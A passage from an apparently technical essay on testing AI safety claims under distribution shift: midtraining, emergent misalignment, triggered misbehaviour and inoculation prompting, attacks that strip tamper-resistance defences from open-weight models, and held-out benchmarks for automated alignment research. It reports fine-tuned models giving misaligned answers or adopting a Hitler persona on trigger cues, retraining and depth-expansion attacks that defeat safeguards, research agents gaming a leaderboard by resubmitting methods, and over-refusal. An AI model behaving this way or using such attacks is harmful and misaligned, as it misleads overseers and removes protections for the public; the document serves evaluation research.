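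The two versions of the charter model were hard to tell apart in conversation. They knew the charter about equally well and claimed to prefer rules to profit at about the same rate, but one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. This is an example of the gap that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young warn about. Baines and colleagues compare this result to a finding by Qi and others at Anthropic, whose reward-seeking model took destructive actions but looked normal in chat tests.

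Baines and colleagues also tested rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. The midtraining documents covered all seven clauses of the charter, but the fine-tuning examples used only five. Models learned those five fully even without midtraining. On the other two, midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53% and the smaller Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them. In a second setting, a fictional version of Python, models followed the undemonstrated rules less as fine-tuning went on.

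Both studies found that midtraining can have a clear effect close to the training data, but that the effect weakens further away and later training can override it. In one comparison by Baines and colleagues, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the later training used worked examples, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's models also went through. Models that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

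Other groups have had better results. Baines and colleagues report that Kutasov and others at Anthropic trained a model on documents about its constitution, a written statement of the values it should have. The model then behaved better on held-out agent tests, and the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. Chloe Li and others found that documents about a model's specification could shape what it learned from later fine-tuning. A rise from 19% to 53% on undemonstrated rules is also real transfer, but following those rules about half the time is not enough to support a claim that midtraining covers whatever the demonstrations leave out.

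Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model per condition, and they expect that leading companies have more effective methods than the public ones they used. They conclude that public evidence does not yet justify confidence in midtraining as a solution to distribution shift.

### Fine-tunes that look harmless

Fine-tuning can also have undesirable effects outside the subject of the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and other researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. On questions unrelated to programming, the models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. About 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to a set of general questions were misaligned. A test limited to programming would have found the insecure code but not these answers, so it couldn't have supported a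 developer's claim that the effect was confined to code.

How much emergent misalignment a test finds depends on its questions and on how a judge scores the answers. The essay *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* applied the original study's 48 preregistered questions to Qwen3-4B, a small model, after fine-tuning it on ordinary datasets about medicine, finance, customer support, cybersecurity and fiction. The original scoring method found misalignment, but many of the answers it flagged seemed to have a more ordinary explanation. For example, the model trained on fiction drifted into storytelling when asked a serious question, and another model, trained to write database queries, replied to users with queries.

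The essay distinguishes three levels of generalization, using the example of a model trained on risky financial advice. The model may give risky financial advice when someone asks about finance. It may bring that advice into its answers to open questions, such as what it would wish for. Or it may become hostile to human values in general, which is the only level the essay calls "emergent". When the judge was told to count only that level, the rates dropped, but small amounts of misalignment remained on some kinds of question. Switching to the eight hand-picked questions from the original study did not change the conclusions.

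One of the original researchers replied that the team had tuned its scoring to the models it was studying. For example, its judge set aside irrelevant code because models trained on code sometimes produce it for no reason. The researcher accepted that scoring errors matter when comparing how strongly different models are affected, but considered them less important for deciding whether the effect exists, since reading the answers can confirm that.

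The narrow definition suits research into why models change character, but it is less suited to deciding whether a fine-tuned model is safe to release. Bad advice could endanger someone who asks whether to go diving alone with borrowed equipment, whether the model has turned malicious or slipped into fiction. Anyone claiming that a fine-tune is harmless should therefore count all harmful answers, including those the essay excludes.

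### Misbehaviour that returns near the training data

Even a broad set of general questions can miss the problem, because a model may learn to misbehave mainly in contexts that resemble its training data. Researchers call this conditionalization. Dubiński and colleagues produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient. All the poisonous recipes were for fish or seafood. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

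They found the same pattern with insecure code, after three changes to the training that each appeared to have prevented emergent misalignment. One was to mix the code with ordinary helpful conversations, and another was to train on such conversations afterwards. In the third, the users in the training data asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, which gave the model an innocent reason to write it. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions, with and without a cue that recalled the training data.

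| Fine-tuning data | Model | No cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

In the second and third rows, the cue was only an instruction to format the answer as Python text. Neither the questions nor the misbehaviour had anything to do with programming.

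Training on ordinary conversations afterwards nearly eliminated the effect, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the cue. Mixing in good data was much less effective than it looked. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the general questions, but with the cue, 25.0% of its answers were misaligned.

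Here the problem showed up in the test that resembled the training data, but not in the test on unfamiliar data. A claim that fine-tuning did no harm therefore needs both tests. The developers are in the best position to run the test that resembles the training data, because they can take cues from that data. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know which training data was bad is unlikely to guess the right cues.

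Conditionalization also complicates inoculation prompting, one of the more promising remedies for emergent misalignment. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that requests or permits the bad behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model. The examples then show a model doing what it was asked or allowed to do, so training on them is less likely to make it behave badly in general. The Anthropic researchers who studied reward hacking found the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

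Such a reduction is hard to interpret, because the method also changes how closely the test resembles the training data. If every training example contains an instruction and the test prompts do not, the model may show less of everything it learned, good or bad. The bad behaviour might still appear when a prompt contains something like that instruction.

Dubiński and colleagues found an extreme case of this. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that can make it adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a prompt contains a particular formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the models gave Hitler as their name in 31% of replies to such prompts. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of replies. But when the test included the inoculation instruction from training, the rate was close to 100%. Some models also adopted the persona after instructions that shared only a few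 words with the original, or even said the opposite. A different inoculation instruction worked better, and only close copies of it brought the persona back.

The problem was smaller under conditions closer to Anthropic's. GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions, then tested on other questions with the inoculation instruction repeated. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if the training data came from GPT-4.1 itself, and 21.6% if it came from another model. Including written reasoning in the training data cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Anthropic's training used the model's own outputs and included reasoning, which may explain some of its success. However, the 75% to 90% reduction comes from tests without the inoculation instruction, and Dubiński and colleagues' models often looked aligned in such tests too.

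In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) midtrained a model on documents about AI systems that may misbehave in one special context, marked by a newly invented token, but behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with system prompts that placed it in that context, and tested it without the token. It gave misaligned answers to 21% of new questions on the same subjects, compared with 49% for a matching model without the midtraining. On six broader tests, the average rates were 17% and 41%. As a control, they used the same kind of system prompts without the midtraining. This did not reduce misalignment, so the change of prompt between fine-tuning and testing cannot explain the improvement on its own.

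Misalignment still occurred outside the special context. Prompts similar to those in the fine-tuning data increased it even without the token. The method was also unreliable on a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and O'Brien and colleagues found that it did not outperform ordinary inoculation prompting.

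## When must a test include an attacker, and how strong should the attacker be?

Most of the tests described so far used inputs chosen in advance. An attacker can keep trying different inputs, or different changes to the model, and use whichever works. A claim about attackers is therefore a claim about the worst case, which a test on a new dataset doesn't measure.

### Average failure and worst-case failure

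Let A be the set of attacks that the attacker is able to carry out, and let a loss of 1 mean that the model did what the attacker wanted. If the attacks are ways of rewriting a prompt, the failure rate under attack is the expected worst loss:

R_adv(f) = E_(x,y)∼P [max_(a∈A) ℓ(f(a(x)), y)]

For each request x, the attacker picks the most damaging rewriting a, and the formula then averages over requests. A test on a new dataset instead estimates R_Q, where each request appears in the form it has in the dataset.

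A model's failure rate on a dataset can be far below an attacker's success rate. Suppose there are 20 ways to reword a request, and each gets past the model's refusals on a different 5% of requests. The model would fail on about 5% of a dataset that mixes the rewordings at random, but an attacker who tries all 20 would succeed on every request.

With a downloaded model, the attacker can also change the weights. One changed copy then serves for every request, so the maximum moves outside the average:

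R_adv(f) = max_(a∈A) E_(x,y)∼P [ℓ(a(f)(x), y)]

Here a(f) is the model after attack a. Nobody can try every attack in A, so a real test finds only the worst of the attacks tried, which gives a lower bound on R_adv. A successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed one may only mean that the tester gave up early or ran it badly.

### Which claims need an attacker

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) distinguishes average-case safety from worst-case security. Average-case safety concerns ordinary users, who might accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for their own purposes, while worst-case security concerns people who want to remove the safeguards.

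A claim about ordinary users doesn't need an attacker, although it may still need an out-of-distribution test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful material. They fine-tuned the protected model on Wikipedia text, which has no particular connection to weapons, and the protection quickly stopped working. That test is enough for someone who only wants to know whether circuit breaking survives normal use.

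Testing a claim that a method prevents misuse requires an attacker, especially when anyone can download the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict access and monitor inputs and outputs. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the company can do neither once the weights are public, and that users can then also change the weights. It recommends testing such models both with and without adversarial pressure. When it was published, it found no public evidence that the leading developers of downloadable models were rigorously testing what their models could do with the safeguards removed.

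### Testing a defence against the attack it was trained on

Developers often make a model more robust by attacking it during training and correcting its failures. If they then test it with the same attack on new requests, the test is in-distribution because the model was trained against that attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed a test like this on past-tense questions after training on examples of refusing them.

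Researchers learned this lesson earlier with adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences. Seven of them worked by disrupting the gradients that attackers normally use to find these alterations. The harmful alterations still existed, but the usual way of finding them no longer worked. The three researchers designed attacks that avoided this obstacle and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

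In 2019, Carlini and other researchers advised people testing defences to state precisely what the attacker can do and to adapt their attacks to the defence. This was hard to do well. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry broke thirteen more defences whose developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. In 2025, Nasr and other researchers found that adaptive attacks also defeated most of the published jailbreak and prompt injection defences they tested.

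### Running the same attack again

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a defence that first makes a model unlearn hazardous knowledge, then trains it to withstand simulated retraining by an attacker. The paper tested TAR against 28 attacks, most of them variations on fine-tuning, and reported resistance for up to 5,000 training steps. It called TAR the first method robust under the testing it considered.

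Qi and colleagues repeated three of those attacks with the original code and settings, running each five times with different random seeds. The original paper reported that two of the attacks failed, leaving accuracy on WMDP's biology questions at about the level of guessing, and that the third raised it to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack's best run exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning.

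The original results were within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate reports of single runs. But a single run estimates what happens on one attempt, and an attacker can make several. If one attempt works with probability q, at least one of k attempts works with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k

An attack that works 30% of the time would succeed at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time. For a security claim, the attacker's best result over several runs is therefore more informative than the average.

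Qi and colleagues found the same problem with RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful material towards random noise. The original test code never shuffled the training data, so every run gave the same result. When they turned shuffling on, the worst of five runs left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one at two of the three retraining strengths tested.

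They also worked out why some attacks on TAR had failed. The first few updates were so large that they damaged the model, which then learned little. Changing the training schedule slightly to keep those updates small made the attack work much more consistently. As with the attacks on image classifiers, the obstacle was easy to avoid once someone looked for it.

A defence can also appear strong because it has damaged the model. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on biology questions in the standard format, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in chat format. A later version fixed this, but that version often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It also complied more often with harmful requests on other subjects, and its compliance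 rate on one benchmark rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

### Retraining at several strengths

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of defences against ordinary retraining in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They varied one setting, the size of each weight update, across five levels. Each run stopped once accuracy on WMDP's biology questions passed 60%, or after 510 steps if it never did. The table gives the average final accuracy over three runs, with the average number of steps in brackets.

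| Model | Before retraining | Weakest retraining | Second weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unprotected | 48.2% | 60.7% (93) | 65.1% (30) | 60.9% (10) |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% (510) | 62.5% (40) | 65.1% (23) |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% (510) | 62.9% (40) | 65.0% (33) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% (510) | 60.9% (126) | 61.8% (66) |

TAR would look robust to a team that tried only the weakest retraining, because its accuracy barely moved in 510 steps. That retraining was a real attack, since it raised RMU's accuracy by 30 points. At the next level of retraining, TAR's accuracy passed 60% in about 126 steps. The runs stopped there, so it might have gone higher with more training.

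An attacker can choose the level, so the highest number in each row matters most. By that measure, none of these defences held. The attacker only had to change one setting and didn't need to know how any of the defences worked. TAR did slow the attacker down, requiring about three times as many steps as RMU at the two higher levels shown, but that was only a few dozen more steps.

The table is weaker evidence about how much knowledge remained in the weights. Even the unprotected model rose from 48% to above 60%, so the retraining must have added either facts or skill at handling the questions. The T and V test is better suited to measuring remaining knowledge because it keeps the tested facts out of the retraining. Whether the ability came from old or new knowledge doesn't matter for a claim that a safeguard will stop people from giving a model this ability.

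### A limit on defences that slow retraining

Rosati and colleagues also asked whether a better defence of this kind could succeed. They treat such defences as attempts to control how quickly training converges, meaning how many steps it needs to reach a low error. Each step moves the weights a short distance in a direction that lowers the error. Where the error surface curves sharply, a long step overshoots, so the steps have to be short and training needs more of them. A defender can therefore slow an attacker by making the surface curve more sharply.

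Their own method, SpecDef, does this by multiplying certain values in the weights by a large number, α, and adding layers that cancel the effect on the model's outputs. Attempts to retrain the model then fail. With a large enough α, every retraining run on a Llama model that had undergone unlearning collapsed. They also tried three training algorithms that account for curvature, and none overcame the defence at high values of α. Many papers would have called the method robust on these results alone.

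Instead, they designed an attack using what they knew about SpecDef. They proved that an attacker who makes the protected part of the network k times deeper can spread the distortion over the added layers, which reduces its effect from α to

α^(1/k)

With α at one million, doubling the depth leaves an effective multiplier of 1,000, and tripling it leaves 100. The number of parameters the attacker needs grows in proportion to k, while the defender has to increase α exponentially to keep up. In an experiment on a small model, undoing the defence took about four times as many parameters when α was 100,000 and about ten times as many when it was 10 million. Increasing α a hundredfold therefore raised the number of parameters needed by a factor of only about 2.5.

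Under standard assumptions about neural networks, the same limit applies to any method that protects a model only by slowing its retraining in this way. Rosati and colleagues conclude that these methods can help prevent accidents and deter people with few resources, but offer little protection against well-resourced attackers. The proof doesn't rule out defences that work differently, such as ensuring that a model never learns the dangerous material.

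### Stating an attack budget

Rejecting a defence because someone eventually broke it may seem unfair, since an attacker with unlimited resources can defeat any safeguard on a downloadable model, if only by training a new model from scratch. If that counts as failure, every defence fails and the test can't distinguish strong defences from weak ones.

The answer is to limit the attacks to those that fit within a stated budget, B:

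R_adv(f; B) = the worst failure rate over all attacks that cost at most B

This rate cannot fall as B grows, because a larger budget still allows every attack that a smaller one does. A single test measures the rate at only one budget, and defences differ in how soon and how steeply the rate rises. Qi and colleagues compare this to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful even though the same safe would not withstand a whole weekend of attack.

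*Deep Ignorance* specifies its attacker's resources more fully than most papers do. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The stricter of their filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, and they observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had struggled to last more than a few dozen steps.

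The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost at about $200. Its author knows of no rigorous study of how such costs grow with model size, so the result may not carry over to much larger models.

The number of steps also doesn't fully describe a budget, because the size of the updates matters too. When Rosati and colleagues tested one of the filtered models, it was still at 47.6% after 510 steps at their second-strongest level of retraining, but reached 61.8% after about 126 steps at the strongest. The updates in *Deep Ignorance* were between these two levels in size, so the results are less contradictory than they seem from the step counts alone (10,000 and 126).

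The tests differed too. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Rosati and colleagues report accuracy on the benchmark without describing such a correction. The filtered model scored 40.8% before retraining and 61.8% after, and some of each score may therefore come from shortcuts in the test.

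The attacker's budget should also cover the text they can put in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. They note that an attacker who already has the right passage may gain little from the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources.

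### Comparing with a model that never had the knowledge

Filtered models are also a useful baseline for judging unlearning. Enough retraining will teach hazardous material to any capable model, even one that has never seen it, so an unlearning method cannot be expected to prevent that. At best, it can make the attacker do as much work as they would starting from a filtered model.

This is a fairer standard than whether accuracy ever comes back. O'Brien and colleagues have released both filtered and unfiltered models, so a researcher could apply unlearning to an unfiltered model and compare it with its filtered counterpart under the same attack budget, without training a large model twice. If the two gain accuracy at the same rate, the unlearning method has done about as well as removal could.

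The comparison works best when it covers the whole attack, because two models can end at the same accuracy after very different amounts of attacker effort. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing downloadable models, therefore measures behaviour throughout fine-tuning, not only before and after it.

### How a claim reads with its budget

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presented an immunization defence called BECON. Immunization means training a model before release so that later harmful fine-tuning makes slow progress. BECON makes the error surface for harmful data both badly shaped for training and nearly flat around the released model, so each update helps the attacker only a little. According to the paper's summary, BECON achieves "robust defense against adversarial fine-tuning".

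To test this for downloadable models, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on only harmful examples and measured what share of its answers to malicious questions a moderation model judged harmful. The table shows this share after different numbers of passes through the harmful data.

| Defence | 5 passes | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |
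| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |

With the attacker's budget included, the claim would be that BECON kept harmful answers below 4% for ten passes at one level of retraining, but not for twenty, and that after 100 passes it was about as harmful as models with other defences. The claim also has to state the level of retraining, because with five passes, larger updates alone raised the share of harmful answers from 1% to 34%, and still larger ones raised it to about 55%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude much the same in the body of the paper, where they write that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it".

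These results come from one random seed. At 20 passes, where RepNoise seemed better, the researchers ran both defences with three seeds, and BECON did better on average, with 26% harmful answers against 32% for RepNoise. The gap is larger if an attacker can try three times and keep the most harmful result, which was 27% for BECON and 44% for RepNoise.

The paper's unlearning result also needs a stated attacker budget. After three passes of retraining, a model unlearned with NPO, an existing method, rose from 26% to 51% on WMDP's biology questions, while one that also used BECON stayed at about 26%. The paper concludes that the combination effectively prevents recovery. But in a separate test with a very small budget of 60 retraining examples, the model with BECON reached 36%, which is far below the 63% for NPO alone but above the starting point.

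BECON failed against an attacker who trained for longer, but it passed a test on new data. The main attacks used harmful examples from the same collection that BECON had trained on, although no example appeared in both sets. In the new-data test, the harmful examples came from a different source and made up 10% of otherwise ordinary fine-tuning data. The share of harmful answers stayed below 3% on all three tasks, compared with 11% to 16% without the defence. However, the attacker in this test was also weaker, because most of the training data was harmless, so the result would be poor evidence that the weights are safe to release.

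A test showing that a defence withstands a limited amount of fine-tuning is better evidence for a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers. The company controls the number of passes and the size of the updates, so it can keep every customer within the tested limits, which nobody can enforce once the weights are public.

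## How is a held-out test chosen so that it tests the claim?

Most claims about generalization cover conditions that nobody controls. Researchers can test only a few of those conditions, so they have to choose ones from which they can infer something about the rest. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made this choice for ten alignment failures in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, where they used AI agents to search for training methods that reduce each failure. An agent that tries many methods against a score can easily raise the score in ways that have little to do with the failure, so the study needed good held-out tests.

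### Same mechanism, different distribution

The ten failures included deception, power seeking, compliance with jailbreaks, obedience to injected instructions, and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and get the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared a leaderboard and built on each other's work. They knew which benchmarks were used for scoring but never saw the test questions. A monitor checked their code to stop them from training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model.

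For each failure, Chen and colleagues also held out one benchmark. It had to involve the same mechanism of failure as the benchmarks the agents were working on, but its examples had to come from a different distribution. The mechanism had to match because a fix for one mechanism may do nothing for another. For example, a model may lie because it is under pressure or because someone has instructed it to lie. If the agents had worked on lying under pressure and the held-out benchmark had tested instructed lying, a bad result could have meant either that the fix failed to generalize or that it addressed a different problem.

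The held-out benchmarks differed from the others in scenario, domain or format. For power seeking, the agents worked partly on text-adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, and the held-out test changed the scenario by using other games from it. For hallucination, meaning claims that a source document does not support, the held-out test changed the domain by using a separate dataset about whether summaries are consistent with their sources. For prompt injection, the format changed too, because the held-out test, InjecAgent, has the model act as an agent that uses software tools.

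New games from the same benchmark are a smaller change than InjecAgent, because they keep the benchmark's format and scoring, while InjecAgent changes both domain and format. None of the ten tests changes format alone, so if a method failed on InjecAgent, the result would not show which change was responsible. Fomin avoided choosing which dataset to hold out by holding out each one in turn, but doing that here would have meant repeating a search of up to 48 hours for each benchmark.

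A benchmark must also be able to show improvement. Chen and colleagues required the untrained model to score between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety benchmark. Above that range, the model has little room to improve, and below it, the model may be unable to do the task. They also read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to check that the labels were right and that bad responses showed the failure being tested rather than a misunderstanding of the task.

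### Naming the shift

Hupkes and colleagues provide a taxonomy, GenBench, for describing how test data differs from training data. It classifies a test by its motivation, the type of generalization, the type and source of the shift, and the stages of training between which the shift occurs. They applied it to 619 experiments from 449 papers.

The type of shift depends on whether the inputs x change, the right answers y change, or both. In a covariate shift, only the inputs change:

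p_test(x) ≠ p_train(x), but p_test(y | x) = p_train(y | x)

Hupkes and colleagues call it a label shift when the right answer for the same input changes. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. In a full shift, the inputs change too.

Chen and colleagues' two criteria nearly require a covariate shift, because they keep the task the same and change the examples. Their held-out test for privacy violations may not keep the task the same. It covers the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and a disclosure that is legal under one law may be illegal under another. A model could fail such a test by correctly applying what it had learned about other rules.

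The source of the shift affects how much control the researcher has over it. The extra MACHIAVELLI games come from an existing collection, and Chen and colleagues could decide where to split it. The summary dataset's differences from the other hallucination benchmarks depend on how its creators happened to build it. Researchers have the most control when they generate the test data themselves.

GenBench has no category for an important shift in this study, the one between the benchmarks used to select methods and the held-out benchmarks. Its categories cover shifts between pretraining data, later training data and test data. The agents were not allowed to train on any benchmark, but they kept the methods that did well on the scored benchmarks, which made those benchmarks familiar. A researcher who compared only the training data with the test data would overlook this shift.

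### What a fixed mechanism leaves out

Keeping the mechanism the same is contestable because it makes a failure easier to interpret but narrows what a success can support. A method that passes the held-out deception test has reduced lying under pressure in a new setting, but models may also lie for other reasons. Cooney and colleagues' lie detectors, for example, did much worse on lies that models were trained to tell than on lies they were instructed to tell.

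Researchers also have to judge whether two tests share a mechanism. For reward hacking, the agents worked on tasks such as tampering with a grading rubric, while the held-out test offered a choice between reward and ethics in text adventures. Chen and colleagues treat both as exploiting a proxy for what the user wants, but a sceptic could reasonably call them different problems. Researchers therefore need to define the mechanism before they see any results, or they could dismiss any failed test as a test of something else.

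The criterion still seems right for testing whether a particular fix generalizes, as long as the claim names the mechanism. The deception test can support the claim that a fix reduces lying under pressure, but not the broader claim that it reduces deception. A researcher who wants to make the broader claim can add a held-out test with a different mechanism and report the result separately. A bad result on that test would show where the fix stops working without casting doubt on the narrower claim.

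### A score that requires improvement everywhere

For each benchmark b, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the training had closed:

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (optimum_b − baseline_b)

The best possible score is 1, so a model that improves from 0.60 to 0.70 has closed 25% of the gap. A model that gets worse has a negative value. Because the baseline comes from the same model on the same questions, a difficult benchmark does not by itself make a method look bad.

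The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the k-th root of the product of k numbers. Suppose a method closes 90%, 88% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks. The ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is 25%. If the method made no progress on one benchmark, or made the model worse on it, the overall score would be zero.

This happened to a milder degree in a sycophancy experiment where the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Their best method closed 37.0% of the gap on one benchmark but 1.1% on another, and its overall score was 4.5%.

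The geometric mean works badly when some measures have almost no room for improvement, because one that stays at its baseline makes the whole score zero. For later runs that targeted ten failures at once, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean over only the failures that improved, then multiplied it by the share of failures that improved. A method that helped with only one of the ten failures could therefore score at most a tenth of what it scored on that failure.

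### Training towards one benchmark

To check whether the agents needed several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues ran a team on prompt injection with only the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse. The agents had not seen test questions from any of the three, so ordinary leakage does not explain the difference.

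A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams of eight agents trained and scored 453 methods in total, with each team working on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap in the HarmBench team, 24.2% in the JailbreakBench team and 79.2% in the StrongREJECT team. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks it had not used. For every team, scores rose on one benchmark and fell on the other two, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

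In the main experiments, the agents worked on several benchmarks at once, and the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. This suggests that the variety of benchmarks helped the methods generalize. It also means that a high score on one benchmark would have been poor evidence that any of the jailbreak methods would work on other tests, even other tests of refusal.

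### When a held-out benchmark becomes a validation set

Those ten held-out results were a fair test because the leaderboard had ranked the methods without using the held-out benchmarks. But Chen and colleagues also wanted to test one method per failure further, and they chose whichever of the leading methods had the highest held-out score. They point out that this turned the held-out benchmark into a validation set.

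The best of several noisy scores is usually too high. The benchmarks had about 200 test examples on average, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for a model with a true accuracy of 50%. If all the methods were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would overstate the true accuracy by an average of about 3 points with three methods and about 9 points with 150. The real effect is probably smaller, since the methods all face the same questions and tend to make some of the same errors.

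A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of those, the agent had tried to exploit this noise by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

Selection also affects the study's comparison with people. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose training methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on. But the agents could learn from the scores of about 150 methods per failure, while the researchers submitted their ideas without feedback. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison, and note that taking the best of so many scores biases the agents' result upwards.

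The final test was Petri, an open-ended audit. An AI auditor receives a description of the failure, invents a new scenario to provoke it, and talks to the model being tested for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10 (worst). These ratings had no influence on which methods were selected. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length, both at the original sizes and at sizes up to 4.7 times as large. The audit is not an adaptive attack with a stated budget, so it doesn't support claims about determined attackers. The larger models also did well on the held-out benchmarks, but this is slightly weaker evidence because those benchmarks had helped choose the methods.

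Petri audit results sometimes differed from results on the scored benchmarks. In an extra run on sycophancy, the agents could train only methods that a judge considered novel. Their best method beat the original one on the scored benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than no training.

In other runs, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri to score each attempt. The best attempt reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise this score, Petri was no longer a held-out test, and a claim that the new behaviour generalizes would need a different one.

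### How well the ranking predicted the audit

For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different points on the leaderboard, running 100 three-turn audits for each. Lower audit ratings mean safer behavior.

| Failure | Untrained model | Bottom of ranking | 10th percentile | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

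Methods in the middle of the ranking were much safer than those at the bottom and about as safe as those at the top. For prompt injection, the middle method achieved 6.2 of the 6.6 points of improvement. For deception, the top method did no better than the middle one. The bottom deception method had made small gains on every scored benchmark, yet it was significantly worse than the untrained model in the audit.

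Chen and colleagues give three possible explanations for the flattening. The benchmarks may be able to produce only a limited amount of generalization. The small models may already be about as safe as 30 minutes of training can make them. Or the returns may be steady on a logarithmic scale and only look flat on a linear one. With four methods for each of two failures, there is too little data to distinguish between these explanations. For now, a researcher choosing among the top methods has little reason to assume that the one with the highest benchmark score will also do best in a new setting.

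### Checking for side effects

A model can look safer by refusing more or by becoming incapable of doing harm, and this may raise its score on a held-out safety benchmark just as it does on the original ones. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected jailbreak methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%.

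The same problem appeared when agents worked on all ten failures at once with a 32-billion-parameter model. The top method scored 48.02, more than twice the best accepted method's 21.61, but failed the check on refusals. Chen and colleagues rejected 73 methods in that run, 69 of which failed this check.

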